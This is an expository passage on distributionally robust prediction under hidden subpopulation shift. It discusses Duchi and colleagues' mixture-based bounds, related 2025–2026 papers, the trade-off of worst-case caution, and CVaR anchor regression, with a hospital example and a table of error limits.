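Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, use no proxy and no record of the groups. They assume instead that the target is a subpopulation of the source that makes up at least a fraction α₀ of it. Formally, the source distribution is a mixture

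P = αQ₀ + (1 − α)Q₁, with α ≥ α₀

where Q₀ is the target and Q₁ is everyone else. This means that no source patient may count more than 1/α₀ times as much in the target. In the hospital example, reweighting by U multiplies the weight of patients who struggle to pay by 9, so hospital Q is equivalent to a subpopulation making up one ninth of hospital P.

Their main method also assumes that the distribution of Y given X is the same in every subpopulation. The worst-case error is then the average loss over the fraction α₀ of patients whose inputs have the highest expected loss. Most inputs occur only once in real data, so the method estimates expected loss by assuming that it is similar for similar inputs.

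Duchi and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden confounder violates the assumption about Y given X, so they also allow U to change the expected loss at any given X by at most δ, which the analyst must choose. The table applies these ideas to the squared error of hospital P's original predictor, with α₀ = 1/9.

| What may differ between subpopulations | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Only the distribution of X | 0.250 |
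| The distributions of X and U, with δ = 0.286 | 0.536 |
| The joint distribution of X and Y, in any way | 0.563 |
| The distributions of X and U, with U recorded in the source | 0.395 |

The predictor's actual error at hospital Q is 0.387. The first limit is lower than this, so it is wrong under latent shift. The second and third are valid but loose. The last is close to the actual error, but it requires the information that hospital P lacks. The second limit depends on δ, and the smallest valid δ here is 0.286, which an analyst could not calculate without knowing U.

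*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) extends the idea of changing group shares to choosing treatments, assuming that treatment effects within each group stay fixed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that minimising the worst error over recorded groups does not directly control the error on an unrecorded group, which can even be higher than under ordinary training.

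The distribution within a group can also shift, as in the earlier example of patients with and without cars. In the image experiments of *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one existing method's accuracy on its worst group fell by about 35 per cent when the make-up of the minority group changed. The paper's method includes such changes in the robustness set.

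### Are worst-case predictors too cautious?

A common objection to worst-case methods is that they sacrifice accuracy to guard against populations that will never occur. In the linear example, the causal coefficient is 1. If γ = 1.5, the predictor that ignores X has an error of 7.5, while the source regression has an error of 1.9. Ignoring X is the best choice only for an analyst who considers a coefficient of −2 plausible.

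One option is to rule out implausible populations. If individual cases can be reweighted in any way, the worst-case population consists of the cases with the largest losses, many of which are large only by chance. In a simulation by Duchi and colleagues, a minority group had a different relation between X and the outcome, and the majority had noisier outcomes. The method that allowed any reweighting concentrated on the noisy majority, while the version that reweighted only by X found the minority.

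The same difference appeared when they predicted whether people convicted of crimes would reoffend. They split the test data by seven characteristics, such as age and race, and measured the error in the worse-off half of each split. Ordinary training gave error rates of 37.5 to 44.6 per cent. Reweighting only by X, with the better of two settings, lowered the rate by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points in six splits and raised it by 0.4 in the other. Allowing any reweighting raised it in all seven, by 1.2 to 10.9 points.

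*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) points out that giving more weight to high-loss cases helps with hidden groups but may fail when the training data also contain corrupted records.

Another option is to fit the robustness set more closely to the shifts in the training data. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, considers training populations in which 90 per cent of the data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10 per cent have shifts of size 3 in another. The average squared shift is 0.9 in both directions, so anchor regression can cover the rare shifts only by expanding its robustness set to size 3 in every direction, which reduces accuracy on the common populations. Londschien's method instead penalises the average squared bias in the worst 10 per cent of the data. Its robustness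 set reaches size 3 in the rare direction but only size 1 in the common one. Because the method reweights only the bias, it does not give a population more weight merely because its outcomes are noisy. In small samples, however, a noisy population can appear biased by chance, and the method may then give it too much weight.

Londschien also describes methods with a different objective, which minimise the largest regret, the difference between a predictor's error and the lowest error possible in the same population. For patients with severe symptoms in the opening example, this moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, halfway between the two groups' return rates. The error falls from 0.25 to 0.202 at hospital P but rises from 0.25 to 0.294 at hospital Q.
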